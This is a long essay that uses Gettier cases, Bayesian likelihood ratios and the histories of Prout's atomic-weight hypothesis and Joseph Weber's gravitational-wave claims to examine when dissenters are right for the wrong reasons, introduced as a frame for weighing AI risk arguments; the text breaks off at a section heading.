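# Right Conclusions from Wrong Evidence: Prout, Weber, Wegener and the Arguments for AI Risk

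## What does it mean to be right in the conclusion and wrong in the evidence?

Scientists sometimes reject a claim because the case for it is bad, and decades later other scientists establish part of it by different means. The original critics then look foolish, often unfairly, because a critic can be right that an argument fails without knowing whether its conclusion is true. The same problem arises with AI risk arguments, meaning arguments that advanced artificial intelligence could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Some of these arguments may have conclusions stronger than their premises support, but a reader who notices this still has to decide what to believe and whether to look further.

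Three scientists illustrate the problem. In 1815 William Prout, an English physician who also did chemistry, noticed that the atomic weights then on record looked like whole multiples of hydrogen's, and he soon proposed that all other atoms are clusters of hydrogen atoms. Chemists later measured some weights that were nowhere near whole numbers. Physicists explained the discrepancy only in the twentieth century, after the discovery of isotopes, which are atoms of the same element that differ in mass.

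Joseph Weber, a physicist at the University of Maryland, built the first detectors for gravitational waves, the ripples in space and time that Einstein's general theory of relativity predicts. His detectors were resonant bars, large aluminium cylinders that he expected to ring when a wave passed, and in 1969 he announced that they had detected waves. Other groups built bars and could not confirm his result. In 2015 the LIGO observatories, which use lasers, made the first direct detection of gravitational waves.

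Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist, argued from 1912 that the continents had once formed a single landmass and had since drifted apart. Most geologists of his day rejected both the idea and the forces he proposed to drive it. By the late 1960s, most geologists accepted moving continents as part of plate tectonics, which explains differently what moves and why.

### What a dissenter puts forward

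Suppose a woman tells her village that the well is unsafe. She says that three people on her street have fallen ill, that the tannery's drain must be leaking into the groundwater, and that the council should pay for a test. Her conclusion is that the well is unsafe, which is true or false whatever anybody thinks. Her evidence is the three illnesses. Her mechanism, the explanation of how the conclusion comes to be true, is the leaking drain. Her request for a test is a request for pursuit, which is work to test or develop a claim and doesn't require believing it.

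Her neighbours can reject her case at any of these points. One says that the three sick people all ate at the same wedding. An engineer points out that the tannery is downhill, so its drain water cannot reach the well. Neither has said whether the water is clean, though half the village will probably take them to mean that it is. A farmer says the water is fine. The council's treasurer has no opinion about the water, but he thinks the test costs too much and refuses to pay for it.

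Now suppose that a dead sheep has been fouling the well for a month. The woman was right that the well was unsafe. She was wrong about the drain, and the illnesses did come from the wedding, so both objections still hold, but the farmer was mistaken. Finding the sheep does not settle whether the treasurer made a bad decision, which depends on what the test cost and how likely an unsafe well looked at the time.

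All four neighbours dismissed her in the ordinary sense of the word, so when somebody says that the experts dismissed Wegener, we should ask which of these things they did. The engineer's kind of objection needs particular care, because ruling out one mechanism counts against a conclusion only to the extent that no other mechanism could make it true, and people often fail to think of all the possible mechanisms.

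### True by luck

The woman held a true belief by luck. The standard philosophical example is a stopped clock, which the English philosopher Bertrand Russell used in his 1948 book *Human Knowledge*. A man looks at a clock that reads ten past four, and it is ten past four. But the clock stopped days ago, and he happened to look during one of the two minutes in the day when it is correct. Russell wrote in *My Philosophical Development* (1959) that the man has a true belief about the time but not knowledge.

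Griffin (2015), in *Russell's Neutral Monist Theory of Desire*, points out that Russell used the stopped clock only to refute the view that true belief is enough for knowledge, so he did not try to show that the man had good reason to trust it. Griffin supplies a reason by supposing that the clock has just come back from a repairer with an assurance that it was in perfect working order. The man is then fully entitled to his belief, but he still does not know the time.

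A dissenter can resemble either man. He may have had respectable evidence that misled him through no fault of his own, or he may have trusted an instrument that a more careful colleague would have checked. Both reach the right conclusion from bad evidence, but critics have a much stronger complaint against the second.

*Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (Gettier, 1963) made the more careful kind of case famous. The three-page article argues against defining knowledge as justified true belief. In one of its two examples, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith will get the job, and he too has ten coins in his pocket, though he doesn't know it. His belief is true, and he validly inferred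 it from a claim he had strong evidence for, but it still seems wrong to say that he knew it.

Most philosophers accept that verdict, but after sixty years they still disagree about what Smith lacks. *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is largely about failed attempts to repair the definition. One repair requires that a known belief not be inferred from a falsehood. That rules out Smith's belief, but not that of a man in a park who sees a perfect robot dog, believes that there is a dog in the field, and is right because a real dog is hiding a few feet away. He formed his belief by looking, not by inference. Robert Nozick proposed a condition called sensitivity, which says that a person knows something only if he would not have believed it had it been false. The man with the stopped clock fails this test, since at half past four he would still have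 read ten past. Most philosophers now reject sensitivity as a requirement, because it oddly implies that someone can know he has hands without knowing that he is not the handless victim of a deceiving demon. Linda Zagzebski argued in 1994 that no such repair could succeed. For any added condition that does not itself guarantee truth, one can find a justified false belief that meets it and change the story so that the belief is true by accident, and the person will still seem not to know.

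Ernest Sosa's answer is the most useful one for judging scientists. He compares a believer to an archer. A shot is accurate if it hits the target and adroit if the archer shot it skilfully. It can be both without hitting because of the archer's skill, as when one gust of wind blows the arrow off course and another blows it back. Sosa calls a shot apt when it hits because of the archer's skill, and he holds that knowledge is apt belief. Saying that Weber or Wegener "was right" means only that his conclusion was accurate. It leaves open whether he reasoned well and whether his reasoning explains why he was right.

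### Credence and the weight of evidence

Stories about luck treat belief as all or nothing. Scientists mostly hold beliefs in degrees, which philosophers call credences (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Bayesian Epistemology*). A credence is a probability between 0 and 1. Dividing the probability that a claim is true by the probability that it is false gives the odds, so a credence of 0.75 is odds of 3 to 1.

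How far should an observation move a credence? Nozick's test comes close to the right question, which is how probable the observation would have been if the claim were false. The likelihood ratio sets that figure against its counterpart. It is the probability of the observation if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Bayes' rule then takes a very simple form:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

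The prior odds are the odds before the observation and the posterior odds are the odds after it. A ratio above 1 supports the claim and a ratio below 1 counts against it. If the ratio is exactly 1, the observation is no evidence either way. A clock that stopped at ten past four shows ten past four whatever the time is, so its reading has a ratio of 1 for anyone who knows that it has stopped.

Orloff and Bloom (2022), in *Bayesian Updating*, a set of MIT course notes, give a medical example whose figures they do not vouch for. Marfan syndrome, a genetic disease of connective tissue, occurs in 1 person in 15,000, so the prior odds of having it are 1 to 14,999. About 70% of people with the syndrome have at least one of three eye problems, compared with 7% of people without it, so the likelihood ratio is 0.7/0.07 = 10. For a patient with at least one of these eye problems, the odds therefore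 rise to about 1 to 1,500.

That is strong evidence, but the patient almost certainly does not have Marfan syndrome. The patient also has a second sign, the ability to wrap one hand around the other wrist so that the thumb covers the little fingernail. If 90% of people with the syndrome can do this and 10% of people in general can, the ratio for this sign is 9, and the two ratios multiply to 90. The odds are now about 6 to 1,000, a credence of roughly 0.6%. If the patient had failed the wrist test, the second ratio would have been 0.1/0.9, or one ninth, and would have cancelled nearly all the effect of the eye problem.

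Three features of this calculation matter for disputes between scientists. First, we can multiply the ratios only if the two signs are independent both among people with the syndrome and among people without it. If some unrelated condition caused both signs, the second would add much less than a factor of 9. Similarly, ten observations that all depend on the same faulty assumption can provide little more evidence than one.

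Second, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior. A patient with one parent who has the syndrome starts at even odds, and the same two signs would take that patient to 90 to 1 in favour. Two doctors, or a dissenter and his critics, can agree completely about the strength of the evidence and still disagree about the conclusion if they start from different odds.

Finally, a low credence does not settle what to do. Orloff and Bloom remark that at 0.6% further testing might be worth it, since the complications can kill. A doctor who orders the test is right to pursue a claim that she still thinks is very likely false.

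### How broadly to word the conclusion

This arithmetic requires knowing exactly which claim is at issue. Specifying the claim is the hardest step in judging a dissenter, because he may be right under one wording and wrong under another.

Making a claim less precise can make it more likely to be right by luck. If a clock has stopped at ten past four, the claim "It is ten past four" is true for two minutes in every twenty-four hours, so someone who reads the clock at a random moment has a 1 in 720 chance of being right. "It is within an hour of ten past four" is true for four hours in every twenty-four, a chance of 1 in 6. The second claim is 120 times more likely to be right, though the person making it has learned nothing more about the time.

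If one claim entails another, the second is at least as probable as the first. Broad claims are therefore easier to vindicate, even when the person making them had no relevant evidence. Russell also gave an early example of this, which Griffin traces to 1912. A man believes that the late prime minister's last name begins with B because he believes that the late prime minister was Balfour. The late prime minister was actually Campbell-Bannerman, so the narrow belief is false, and the broad one is true only because Bannerman also begins with B.

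In Gettier's other example, Smith has good evidence that Jones owns a Ford. He has no idea where his friend Brown is, but he notices that "Jones owns a Ford" entails "either Jones owns a Ford, or Brown is in Barcelona", so he accepts the second claim too. Jones turns out to be driving a rented car, and Brown turns out to be in Barcelona. The second claim is therefore true, but only because of Brown's location, for which Smith had no evidence. Similarly, when later scientists confirm part of an old theory, it may be a part that the original data had no bearing on.

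Whether Weber's conclusion was right depends heavily on how it is worded. "Gravitational waves exist" is true, but many of the physicists who rejected his data already believed it because of general relativity. They denied that his bars had registered the waves. Prout's conclusion can be worded strictly, as "every atomic weight is a whole multiple of hydrogen's", or more loosely, as "heavier atoms consist of smaller units that they have in common", which fared far better.

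A conclusion can also be judged too strictly. Copernicus put the planets on combinations of circles, and they do not move on circles, so on a strict enough wording he was wrong about the solar system. Almost every scientist is wrong by that standard, so it does not help us tell good judgement from bad.

A reasonable compromise is to use the wording that the dissenter asserted and his critics denied at the time, and to settle on it before looking at what later scientists found. This will not always give one answer, because people tend to assert stronger versions of a claim to their supporters and weaker ones under questioning. Critics can also reinterpret what they said. A physicist who told a colleague in 1975 that Weber's waves were nonsense could say in 2016 that he had meant only the data, and nobody could show otherwise unless he had written down his objection carefully.

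## What did Prout claim about atomic weights, and how much of it survived?

People often conflate two claims under the name "Prout's hypothesis". One is that atomic weights are whole multiples of hydrogen's (the multiples claim), and the other is that other atoms consist of hydrogen (the building-block claim). Le Moyne College's *Elements and Atoms*, an annotated edition of Prout's two papers, follows the historian William Brock in distinguishing them.

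The building-block claim would explain the multiples claim, but it does not quite guarantee it. Even if a chlorine atom is a cluster of hydrogen atoms, its weight is a whole number of hydrogen weights only if a cluster weighs exactly as much as its parts do separately. Nineteenth-century chemists also could not weigh a single chlorine atom. They weighed an enormous number together and calculated the average, which is the weight of each atom only if all chlorine atoms are alike. So a chemist who got 35.5 for chlorine could conclude that its atoms are not clusters of hydrogen atoms, but he could also suspect that clusters weigh less than their parts, that chlorine atoms differ from one another, or that he had made a mistake in the laboratory. Chemists tried all of these answers over the next century, and each turned out to be partly right.

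### How Prout got whole numbers

Prout published his 1815 paper anonymously in the *Annals of Philosophy*, a London monthly. He said he had little confidence in his skill as an experimenter and hoped that somebody would "verify or refute" his conclusions. He did some good experiments of his own, but most of the paper rearranges other chemists' measurements.

The clearest place to see what he did is with gases. Equal volumes of gas at the same temperature and pressure contain equal numbers of molecules, so the ratio of two gases' densities is also the ratio of their molecules' weights. Prout relied on something like this principle without stating it clearly. Hydrogen, nitrogen, oxygen and chlorine all have two atoms in each molecule, so their densities give the ratios of their atomic weights too. Giunta (2003), in *Prout's hypothesis*, sets the measured densities that Prout quoted beside the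 ones he adopted. Dividing each by the density of hydrogen gives these weights:

| Gas | Measured density (air = 1) | Weight (hydrogen = 1) | Prout's density (air = 1) | Weight (hydrogen = 1) | Modern weight (hydrogen = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen | 0.073 | 1 | 0.0694 | 1 | 1 |
| Nitrogen | 0.969 | 13.3 | 0.9722 | 14 | 13.9 |
| Oxygen | 1.104 | 15.1 | 1.1111 | 16 | 15.9 |
| Chlorine | 2.483 | 34.0 | 2.5 | 36 | 35.2 |

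The measured densities give only one whole number, 34 for chlorine, which is wrong. Prout's densities give whole numbers in all three cases, so the strength of his evidence depends on how he got those densities.

Prout calculated the densities of oxygen and nitrogen by treating air as a chemical compound with two atoms of nitrogen to every atom of oxygen. He took the atomic weights to be 10 for oxygen and 17.5 for nitrogen, which made air 22.22% oxygen by weight. Air is four parts nitrogen to one part oxygen by volume, so he calculated densities of 1.1111 for oxygen and 0.9722 for nitrogen. But air is a mixture, and the measured densities were closer to the modern values than his were. The ratio of 16 to 14 between his two densities follows from the atomic weights he assumed, so it was not a discovery.

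His treatment of hydrogen was much better. Hydrogen is so light that chemists of the time could hardly weigh it accurately, so Prout calculated its density from ammonia, a heavier gas that others had weighed with care. Three volumes of hydrogen combine with one volume of nitrogen to make two volumes of ammonia, so

(3 × density of hydrogen + 0.9722) / 2 = 0.5902

and the density of hydrogen is 0.0694. The modern figure is about 0.0695. Jean Servais Stas, the Belgian chemist who did most to discredit the multiples claim, wrote in 1860 that Prout had arrived at this density forty years before anybody measured it with any accuracy.

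Stas gave the credit to Prout's hypothesis, but the calculation relies on the false theory of air, not on the hypothesis. With the measured density of nitrogen, 0.969, the same calculation gives hydrogen a density of 0.0705. The measured densities then give atomic weights of 13.8 for nitrogen, 15.7 for oxygen and 35.2 for chlorine, which are not whole numbers. Prout's method was good, and his error happened to move the answer in the right direction.

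For chlorine, Prout started from the density of muriatic acid gas (hydrogen chloride), which two sets of experimenters had independently measured as 1.278. He raised it to 1.2845, arguing that the measured densities of oxygen and nitrogen had been too low by a similar proportion and that the experimenters had used similar methods. Le Moyne College's editor objects that this is far too casual a reason for changing other people's data. Without the change, chlorine's atomic weight comes out at about 35.8.

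Prout rounded the atomic weights of the solids. On his scale oxygen is 10 and hydrogen is 1.25, so his claim required each weight to be a multiple of 1.25. His source for calcium gave 25.1, which he changed to 25, and he noted but did not use another analysis that leads to 25.4. He adopted 17.5 for phosphorus, though he admitted in a footnote that some of his own experiments came closer to 20, a difference of two hydrogen weights. Even if he had used his measurements impartially, they could not have settled the matter, because a 1% error in one weighing of potassium would have changed its atomic weight from 40 times hydrogen's to 39 or 41 times.

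The data gave Prout's claim very little support, though enough to justify looking further. If atomic weights have nothing to do with whole numbers, a weight is equally likely to fall anywhere between one whole number and the next, so its distance from the nearest one will average 0.25. Prout's main table lists experimental weights, mostly from other chemists, beside his own corrected ones. Excluding hydrogen and oxygen, which set the scale, the twelve remaining experimental weights are an average of 0.20 from the nearest whole number when converted to hydrogen units. Chance alone would produce an average that low about one time in ten.

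Prout worded his conclusions cautiously. In 1815 he remarked that nearly all his numbers were divisible by 4 and asked whether everything might consist of hydrogen and oxygen. He stated the multiples claim openly only in a short correction in 1816, where he said that it held for "most, or perhaps all" elements. He also dropped oxygen as a building block and suggested that the "first matter" of the ancient philosophers might be hydrogen, adding that the opinion was not altogether new. Several of his contemporaries, including the chemist Humphry Davy, already suspected that there were too many elements for all of them to be fundamental. Anyone who began with that suspicion needed less numerical evidence to accept Prout's idea than John Dalton did, who held that each element had its own kind of indestructible atom.

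### Forty-five years of weighing

The editor of the *Annals*, Thomas Thomson, took up the idea at once. Brock, in *The Life and Work of William Prout*, reports that Prout admitted writing the anonymous papers when he found that such an eminent chemist had accepted them, then left Thomson to promote the idea and went back to analysing organic substances. In 1825 Thomson published a large set of atomic weights that agreed with the multiples claim. Jöns Jacob Berzelius of Sweden, the leading analytical chemist in Europe, reviewed the work in 1828 and said that the kindest thing Thomson's contemporaries could do was to forget he had ever published it. According to Stas, almost all English chemists nonetheless accepted the claim, while those in Germany and France followed Berzelius.

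Edward Turner, whom the British Association had asked to investigate, decided in 1833 that Prout's claim was not exact, and Frederick Penny in Glasgow agreed in 1839. But in 1839 and 1840 Jean-Baptiste Dumas, working in Paris with the young Stas, obtained a weight for carbon that fitted the claim entirely, and his 1843 experiments on water fitted it too.

Chlorine was the difficulty. In 1842 and 1843 Jean Charles de Marignac, a chemist in Geneva, carefully measured its atomic weight and got about 35.5. He proposed that the common unit was half a hydrogen atom. In the late 1850s Dumas went further and allowed the atomic weights of some elements to be multiples of a quarter of hydrogen's.

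Each reduction in the unit made the claim easier to satisfy. Every number lies within 0.125 of a multiple of a quarter, so agreement with Dumas's version is much weaker evidence than agreement with Prout's would have been. The change also weakened the link to the building-block claim, since no chemist had ever come across half a hydrogen atom.

Stas then spent years on the question. He says he began with almost absolute confidence in Prout's principle, and that for a long time his results contradicted one another depending on which substances and methods he used. In 1860 he published twelve series of measurements on silver, chlorine, potassium, sodium, nitrogen, sulphur and lead, each measuring the ratio between the weights of two substances. He found, for example, that 100 parts of silver correspond to between 69.099 and 69.107 parts of potassium chloride. Prout's law requires 68.981, so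 the prediction missed by about fifteen times the spread of his results. In all twelve series the predicted value fell outside the range Stas observed, even with chlorine taken as 35.5 and lead as 103.5.

His weights included 107.943 for silver, 35.46 for chlorine, 39.13 for potassium and 14.04 for nitrogen, on a scale with oxygen at 8, which halves some of the modern figures. He concluded that the law was a "pure illusion", and that we must regard the elements as distinct entities with no simple relation between their weights.

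The measurements strongly supported the first half of this. The elements he had weighed have no common divisor of any of the proposed sizes. But whether the elements are distinct entities is a question about the building-block claim, and the answer depends on assumptions about how a cluster's weight relates to its parts.

### Marignac's reply

Marignac saw this the same year. His *Researches on the Mutual Relations of Atomic Weights by J. S. Stas* praised the work as a model for other chemists and accepted that the experiments were perfectly exact. He noted that Stas had taken far more care than he had, yet got nearly the same weights, which were no closer to Prout's. He expected that better work would not bring them closer either. But he thought Stas's conclusion was too absolute.

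Marignac's first worry was that repeating an experiment, or reaching the same compound by a different route, shows that a chemist has worked precisely but not that the compound contains its elements in exactly the proportions of their atomic weights. He had found that sulphuric acid becomes stable only when it holds about 1% too much water, and he asked whether silver nitrate or silver sulphide might likewise always hold a small excess of one ingredient. Solid silver might also retain oxygen it had absorbed when molten. He therefore wanted atomic weights from entirely unrelated compounds. Stas's data gave silver an atomic weight of 107.943 by one route and 107.924 by another, and Marignac's earlier work on silver salts of organic acids had given 107.968.

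This was a good objection, because weighing silver nitrate a hundred times does not remove an error that comes from the silver nitrate itself. Later chemists found small errors in Stas's weights, but correcting them did not rescue the law. The modern figure for nitrogen, 14.007, is much nearer to a whole number than Stas's, but the figure for silver, 107.87, is further from 108 than his was, and chlorine's has hardly changed.

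Marignac then argued that even if the measurements were right, Prout's law could not be an illusion. The nine weights he listed from Stas's work differed from the Prout values by 0.056 on average, or one eighteenth of the weight of a hydrogen atom. He thought this too close to be accidental. He compared the law to the gas laws of Boyle and Gay-Lussac, which precise experiments had recently shown to be inexact. Physicists still used them and regarded them as the normal behaviour of gases, apart from disturbances that somebody might one day calculate. Prout's law could likewise express the normal ratios of the atomic weights, apart from some unknown disturbance.

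The figure of 0.056 is weaker evidence than it looks. Marignac counted lead twice, and he counted ammonium as well as the nitrogen in it, so there are really seven independent weights. If each were equally likely to fall anywhere between two multiples of a half, they would come this close to the multiples about once in two hundred tries. But chemists had introduced the half unit because chlorine did not fit the whole one. With whole units, seven random weights would fit as well as these do about one time in eleven. The sample was also unfair, since Stas had chosen these elements partly because chemists believed they obeyed the law, though Marignac did mention that iron, calcium and carbon agreed at least as well. His judgement was reasonable, but he was far too confident in calling an accident impossible.

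Marignac went on to suggest what the disturbance might be. If all matter consists of one kind of primordial atom, and some unknown cause once gathered these into groups, which are the chemical atoms, the same cause might have affected how the groups respond to gravity. The weight of a group then "might not be exactly the sum of the weights" of its members. Marignac had no evidence for this idea and did not claim to have any. He attached no importance to it except as proof that somebody could believe in one primordial matter and still accept Stas's numbers.

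He finished with a point that he credited to Dumas: the unity of matter does not depend on the size of the unit, which could be half a hydrogen atom, or a quarter, or a thousandth. That is true, but no chemist in 1860 could have told a multiple of a thousandth from any other number. With a unit that small, atomic weights, which had been Prout's only evidence for the building-block claim, could no longer count for or against it.

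### Too regular to be chance

Merz (1906), a historian of nineteenth-century thought, wrote that the claim that atomic weights are multiples of hydrogen's had been repeatedly abandoned and revived, and could hardly be maintained any longer. Stas had noticed that ammonium outweighed nitrogen by 4.02 when its four hydrogen atoms should have made the difference exactly 4, and he suspected that the accepted ratio of hydrogen to oxygen was wrong. Marignac thought Stas was trusting his measurements a little too much, but Stas was right. In 1895 the American chemist Edward Morley settled the weight of oxygen at about 15.88 times hydrogen's. *Edward Williams Morley and the Atomic Weight of Oxygen* (2010) calls this the final refutation of Prout's hypothesis in its classical sense, and adds that the hypothesis had influenced the work that established the figure.

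Yet chemists who set oxygen at exactly 16 and let hydrogen be 1.008 found a surprising number of weights close to whole numbers. In *On the tendency of the atomic weights to approximate to whole numbers* (1901), the physicist Robert Strutt tested whether this could be chance, using the method applied above to Prout's table. He assumed that there was nothing special about whole numbers, measured how far the known weights lay from the nearest ones, and calculated that chance would bring them so close about once in a thousand times.

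This figure is the probability of the pattern if the pattern is an accident. That is only half of a likelihood ratio, so it does not put the odds in favour of Prout at a thousand to one, and it leaves open how far such evidence justified his defenders. But the evidence is far better than Prout's, because it uses more weights, measured more accurately. It also suggests that Prout was not merely lucky and had noticed a real regularity in poor data.

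An explanation had to account for both the regularity and the exceptions. In the 1880s the English chemist William Crookes suggested that the atoms of an element might not all weigh the same, and that the atomic weight might be only their average. Calcium's weight of 40 might mean that most of its atoms weigh 40 and a few weigh 39 or 41. William Ramsay, addressing the British Association in 1897, credited the idea to the French chemist Paul Schützenberger and then to Crookes. Ramsay called attempts to find a formula for the atomic weights futile, but thought it "not inconceivable" that the weight of oxygen was an average.

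Crookes's main evidence came from yttrium, a rare metal. Scientific American's *Genesis of the Elements* describes how he separated it into several portions, which all showed the yttrium spectrum but differed in the fainter lines. He inferred that the portions contained atoms of slightly different weights. The differences actually came from traces of other rare metals, and all natural yttrium atoms weigh the same. Crookes was right that atoms of the same element can differ in weight, which he had suggested might rescue Prout's claim, but his evidence for it was wrong.

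### Aston's spectra

The most important evidence came from radioactivity, where the work of Ernest Rutherford and his colleagues led to the discovery of isotopes, which Frederick Soddy named. Lead provided strong confirmation, because uranium and thorium decay into different isotopes of it. Scientific American's *The Complexity of the Chemical Elements* reported in 1918 that lead from an African uranium ore had an atomic weight of about 206.05, while lead from monazite, a mineral containing both uranium and thorium, had an atomic weight of 207.08, a difference too large to be a weighing error.

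At Cambridge, J. J. Thomson and his assistant Francis Aston had meanwhile found that neon, whose atomic weight was 20.2, gave two signals, near 20 and 22. After the First World War Aston built a better instrument, the mass spectrograph. In it, an electric discharge strips electrons from the atoms of a gas, leaving them positively charged. Two narrow slits form them into a thin beam. Charged plates bend the beam and spread it out, and a strong magnet bends it back the other way. Aston arranged the fields so that all particles with the same ratio of mass to charge reach the same place on a photographic plate, whatever their speed. Each kind of atom leaves a line, and he could find its mass by comparing the line with those of carbon and oxygen.

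In *Isotopes and Atomic Weights* (1920), Aston reported that chlorine gave strong lines at 35, 36, 37 and 38, and no trace of one at 35.46, its accepted atomic weight. The lines at 36 and 38 came from hydrogen chloride, a chlorine atom with one hydrogen atom attached. That left two kinds of chlorine, of mass 35 and 37, and no chlorine atom with the weight that Marignac and Stas had measured. Chlorine atoms that had lost two electrons appeared at 17.5 and 18.5, as expected for particles of mass 35 and 37 with a double charge.

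We can reconstruct their figure from modern values. About 75.76% of chlorine atoms are of the lighter kind, with a mass of 34.969, and 24.24% are of the heavier kind, with a mass of 36.966. The average is

0.7576 × 34.969 + 0.2424 × 36.966 = 35.45

Marignac's half unit came from this mixture. If exactly three quarters of the atoms had mass 35 and one quarter had mass 37, the average would be 35.5.

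Isotopes also weaken some of the evidence for Prout's law. Aston warned that an element whose weight is close to a whole number may still be a mixture of isotopes, as silver is. Natural silver contains nearly equal numbers of atoms of mass 107 and 109, so its average is close to 108 although no atom in it weighs 108. Its agreement with Prout's law was one of the coincidences that Marignac had thought impossible. Nitrogen and sodium, however, agree with the law because nearly all the atoms of each have the same mass, which is close to a whole number.

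After measuring eighteen elements, Aston announced what became the whole-number rule. With oxygen set at 16, every atomic mass he had measured was a whole number to within one part in a thousand, except that of hydrogen, Prout's unit, which was 1.008.

Hughes (2009), in *Making isotopes matter*, gives reasons for caution about treating this history as Prout's vindication after a century. Aston began the history of isotopes with Prout in a book of 1922, and the Nobel committee that honoured him the same year presented the discovery as the natural outcome of a long development. Hughes describes a much less orderly process, in which none of the discoverers was following up Prout's data. Soddy proposed isotopes to explain results in radiochemistry. Thomson and Aston came upon neon's second line while studying electrical discharges and took it for a new element, which they called "meta-neon",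 apparently after an element that two theosophists had predicted in a book called *Occult Chemistry*.

### Why hydrogen weighs too much

Hydrogen did not surprise Aston. Physicists then supposed that a nucleus contained hydrogen nuclei, which we now call protons, together with some electrons, and he noted that only hydrogen's nucleus had no electrons. They abandoned this picture after James Chadwick discovered the neutron, which has no electric charge and is slightly heavier than a proton, in 1932. Both kinds of chlorine atom have 17 protons, which makes them chlorine, but one kind has 18 neutrons and the other has 20. Aston's whole numbers are the total number of protons and neutrons in each nucleus.

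Protons and neutrons do not weigh exactly 1, however. A hydrogen atom has a mass of 1.0078 and a neutron 1.0087, so the parts of the lighter chlorine atom, 17 hydrogen atoms and 18 neutrons, have a total mass of 35.289 when separate. The atom has a mass of 34.969, about 0.9% less, because protons and neutrons give off energy when they bind together, and by Einstein's equation E = mc² that energy carries mass away.

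From carbon to uranium, atoms lose between about 0.8% and 0.95% of their mass to binding. Each proton or neutron in these atoms therefore contributes very nearly the same mass, and if we use that mass as the unit, each atom's mass is nearly a whole number. Hydrogen has one proton and nothing to bind it to, so it keeps its full mass and looks 0.8% too heavy. Marignac guessed correctly that a group might not weigh the sum of its parts. This explains why hydrogen doesn't fit with the other elements, but not the fraction in chlorine's atomic weight, which comes mostly from averaging over isotopes.

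A 0.8% difference matters little in a small atom but adds up in a larger one. The most common kind of iron atom, with 56 protons and neutrons, weighs 55.5 times as much as a hydrogen atom. That ratio is halfway between two whole numbers. A chemist who could weigh single atoms in 1815, using hydrogen as the unit, would have found Prout's rule roughly right for the lightest elements but useless for elements as heavy as iron.

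Each of Prout's claims therefore divides into parts that fared differently:

| What is claimed | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Multiples claim** | | |
| The atomic weight that chemists measure for each element is a whole multiple of hydrogen's | False | Chlorine's is 35.2 times hydrogen's |
| Each single atom weighs a whole multiple of a hydrogen atom | Approximate for light atoms, false for heavier ones | The commonest oxygen atom weighs 15.87 hydrogen atoms, and the commonest iron atom 55.5 |
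| Each single atom, hydrogen excepted, weighs nearly a whole number of some common unit | True to about one part in a thousand | Atoms contain whole numbers of protons and neutrons, which lose similar amounts of mass when they bind |
| **Building-block claim** | | |
| Atoms of different elements consist of the same smaller parts | True | All consist of protons and electrons, and all but the commonest kind of hydrogen also contain neutrons |
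| Hydrogen is one of those parts | Approximate | Its nucleus, the proton, is in every atom, but whole hydrogen atoms are not |
| Hydrogen is the only part | False | Neutrons make up about half the mass of most atoms, and more than half in the heaviest |

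## Did the discovery of gravitational waves vindicate Joseph Weber?

Prout noticed a real regularity in poor data, whereas Weber's data may have contained no trace of gravitational waves. Weber claimed that gravitational waves exist, that physicists could build instruments to detect them, and that his own instruments had detected them. He was right about the first two, but the third made him famous.

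### How a bar responds to a wave

A passing gravitational wave stretches every object slightly in one direction while squeezing it in another, then does the reverse, over and over. Physicists measure the strength of the wave by its strain, the change in an object's length divided by its original length. A strain of 10⁻¹⁸ changes the length of a metre rule by about a thousandth of the width of a proton.

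Sejnowski's *Sources of gravity waves* (1974) explains the principle of Weber's detector using two weights joined by a spring. A gravitational wave changes the distance between the weights, the spring pulls back, and the weights start to vibrate. A solid bar acts as its own spring. Weber used aluminium cylinders about 1.5 metres long and weighing about 1.4 tonnes, each hanging from a steel wire in a vacuum tank. A bar this size rings at about 1,660 vibrations a second. A wave near that frequency sets it ringing, and it goes on ringing after the wave has passed. Crystals around the bar's middle produce a voltage when squeezed, which turns the ringing into an electrical signal.

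The bar is always ringing a little, because its atoms jostle one another at room temperature. According to Logan's *Gravitational waves*, a progress report from March 1973, this thermal motion moves the ends of the bar by about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ metres. That is a tenth of the width of a proton, and corresponds to a strain of a little over 10⁻¹⁶. Measuring anything so small was a remarkable achievement, but nobody can tell a weak wave from a chance surge in thermal motion using a single bar.

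Weber's solution was to run two bars and look for moments when both jumped at once. The thermal motion in one bar is independent of that in the other, so they should rarely jump together by accident. At first the bars were about a mile apart. According to Bartusiak's *Bars and Measures* (2000), a car then ran into the building that housed one of them and produced a huge pulse, and Weber realised that he needed more distance. He put one bar at the Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, about 1,000 kilometres from the other in Maryland.

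Some accidental coincidences will still occur. To count them, Weber delayed one bar's signal before comparing it with the other's. If the Maryland record at noon is paired with the Argonne record from two minutes earlier, nothing passing through both bars at the speed of light can make them match, so every match is an accident. Repeating this with many delays gives the accidental rate. If there are more matches without a delay than with any of the delays, something probably affected both bars at once, though it need not have been a gravitational wave.

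### What Weber claimed

In June 1969 Weber announced 17 coincidences in 81 days. He calculated that chance would produce some of them only once in hundreds or thousands of years. Logan reports that this calculation contained a very serious error, but that a correct one still left more coincidences than chance would explain. Weber had also ruled out other causes, including earthquakes, solar flares, electrical storms, surges in the power grid, television broadcasts and cosmic rays. For some time, one other cause remained possible, a disturbance in the room that housed the recording equipment for both bars. The Argonne signal travelled to that room in Maryland by telephone line, so a disturbance there could have looked like a coincidence between distant detectors.

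The following year he claimed much more. He reported 311 coincidences in seven months, concentrated in the direction of the centre of the galaxy, according to the American Physical Society's short history *A Fleeting Detection of Gravitational Waves*. The direction was the most impressive part. Disturbances on Earth tend to follow the 24-hour solar day, but the stars return to the same place in the sky about four minutes earlier each day, so the two cycles drift well apart over several months. Weber's coincidences showed no pattern by solar time, but they peaked at the star times when his bars were best placed to receive waves from the galactic centre. Time magazine reported that he had converted many of the doubters.

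However, a source at the galactic centre should have produced two peaks a day, twelve hours apart. Weber's bars lay east to west, so they responded best to a source directly overhead, and they would respond equally well to one directly underfoot because gravitational waves pass through the Earth almost unaffected. Bartusiak describes a 1970 lecture at which Weber announced a peak every 24 hours and somebody in the audience pointed out the problem. Before long Weber was reporting a peak every 12 hours.

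Weber explained that his group had been adding the second twelve hours of each day to the first, to get better statistics, and that he had misspoken. But data combined this way cannot show whether there are two peaks or one. Logan also cites an earlier set of Weber's results, from February to July 1969, which had a peak when the galactic centre was overhead and a minimum twelve hours later. Weber could not have obtained that plot from combined data. The later results did have two peaks, but these appeared only after a critic had predicted them, so they are much weaker evidence than if Weber had predicted them in advance.

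### Too many waves

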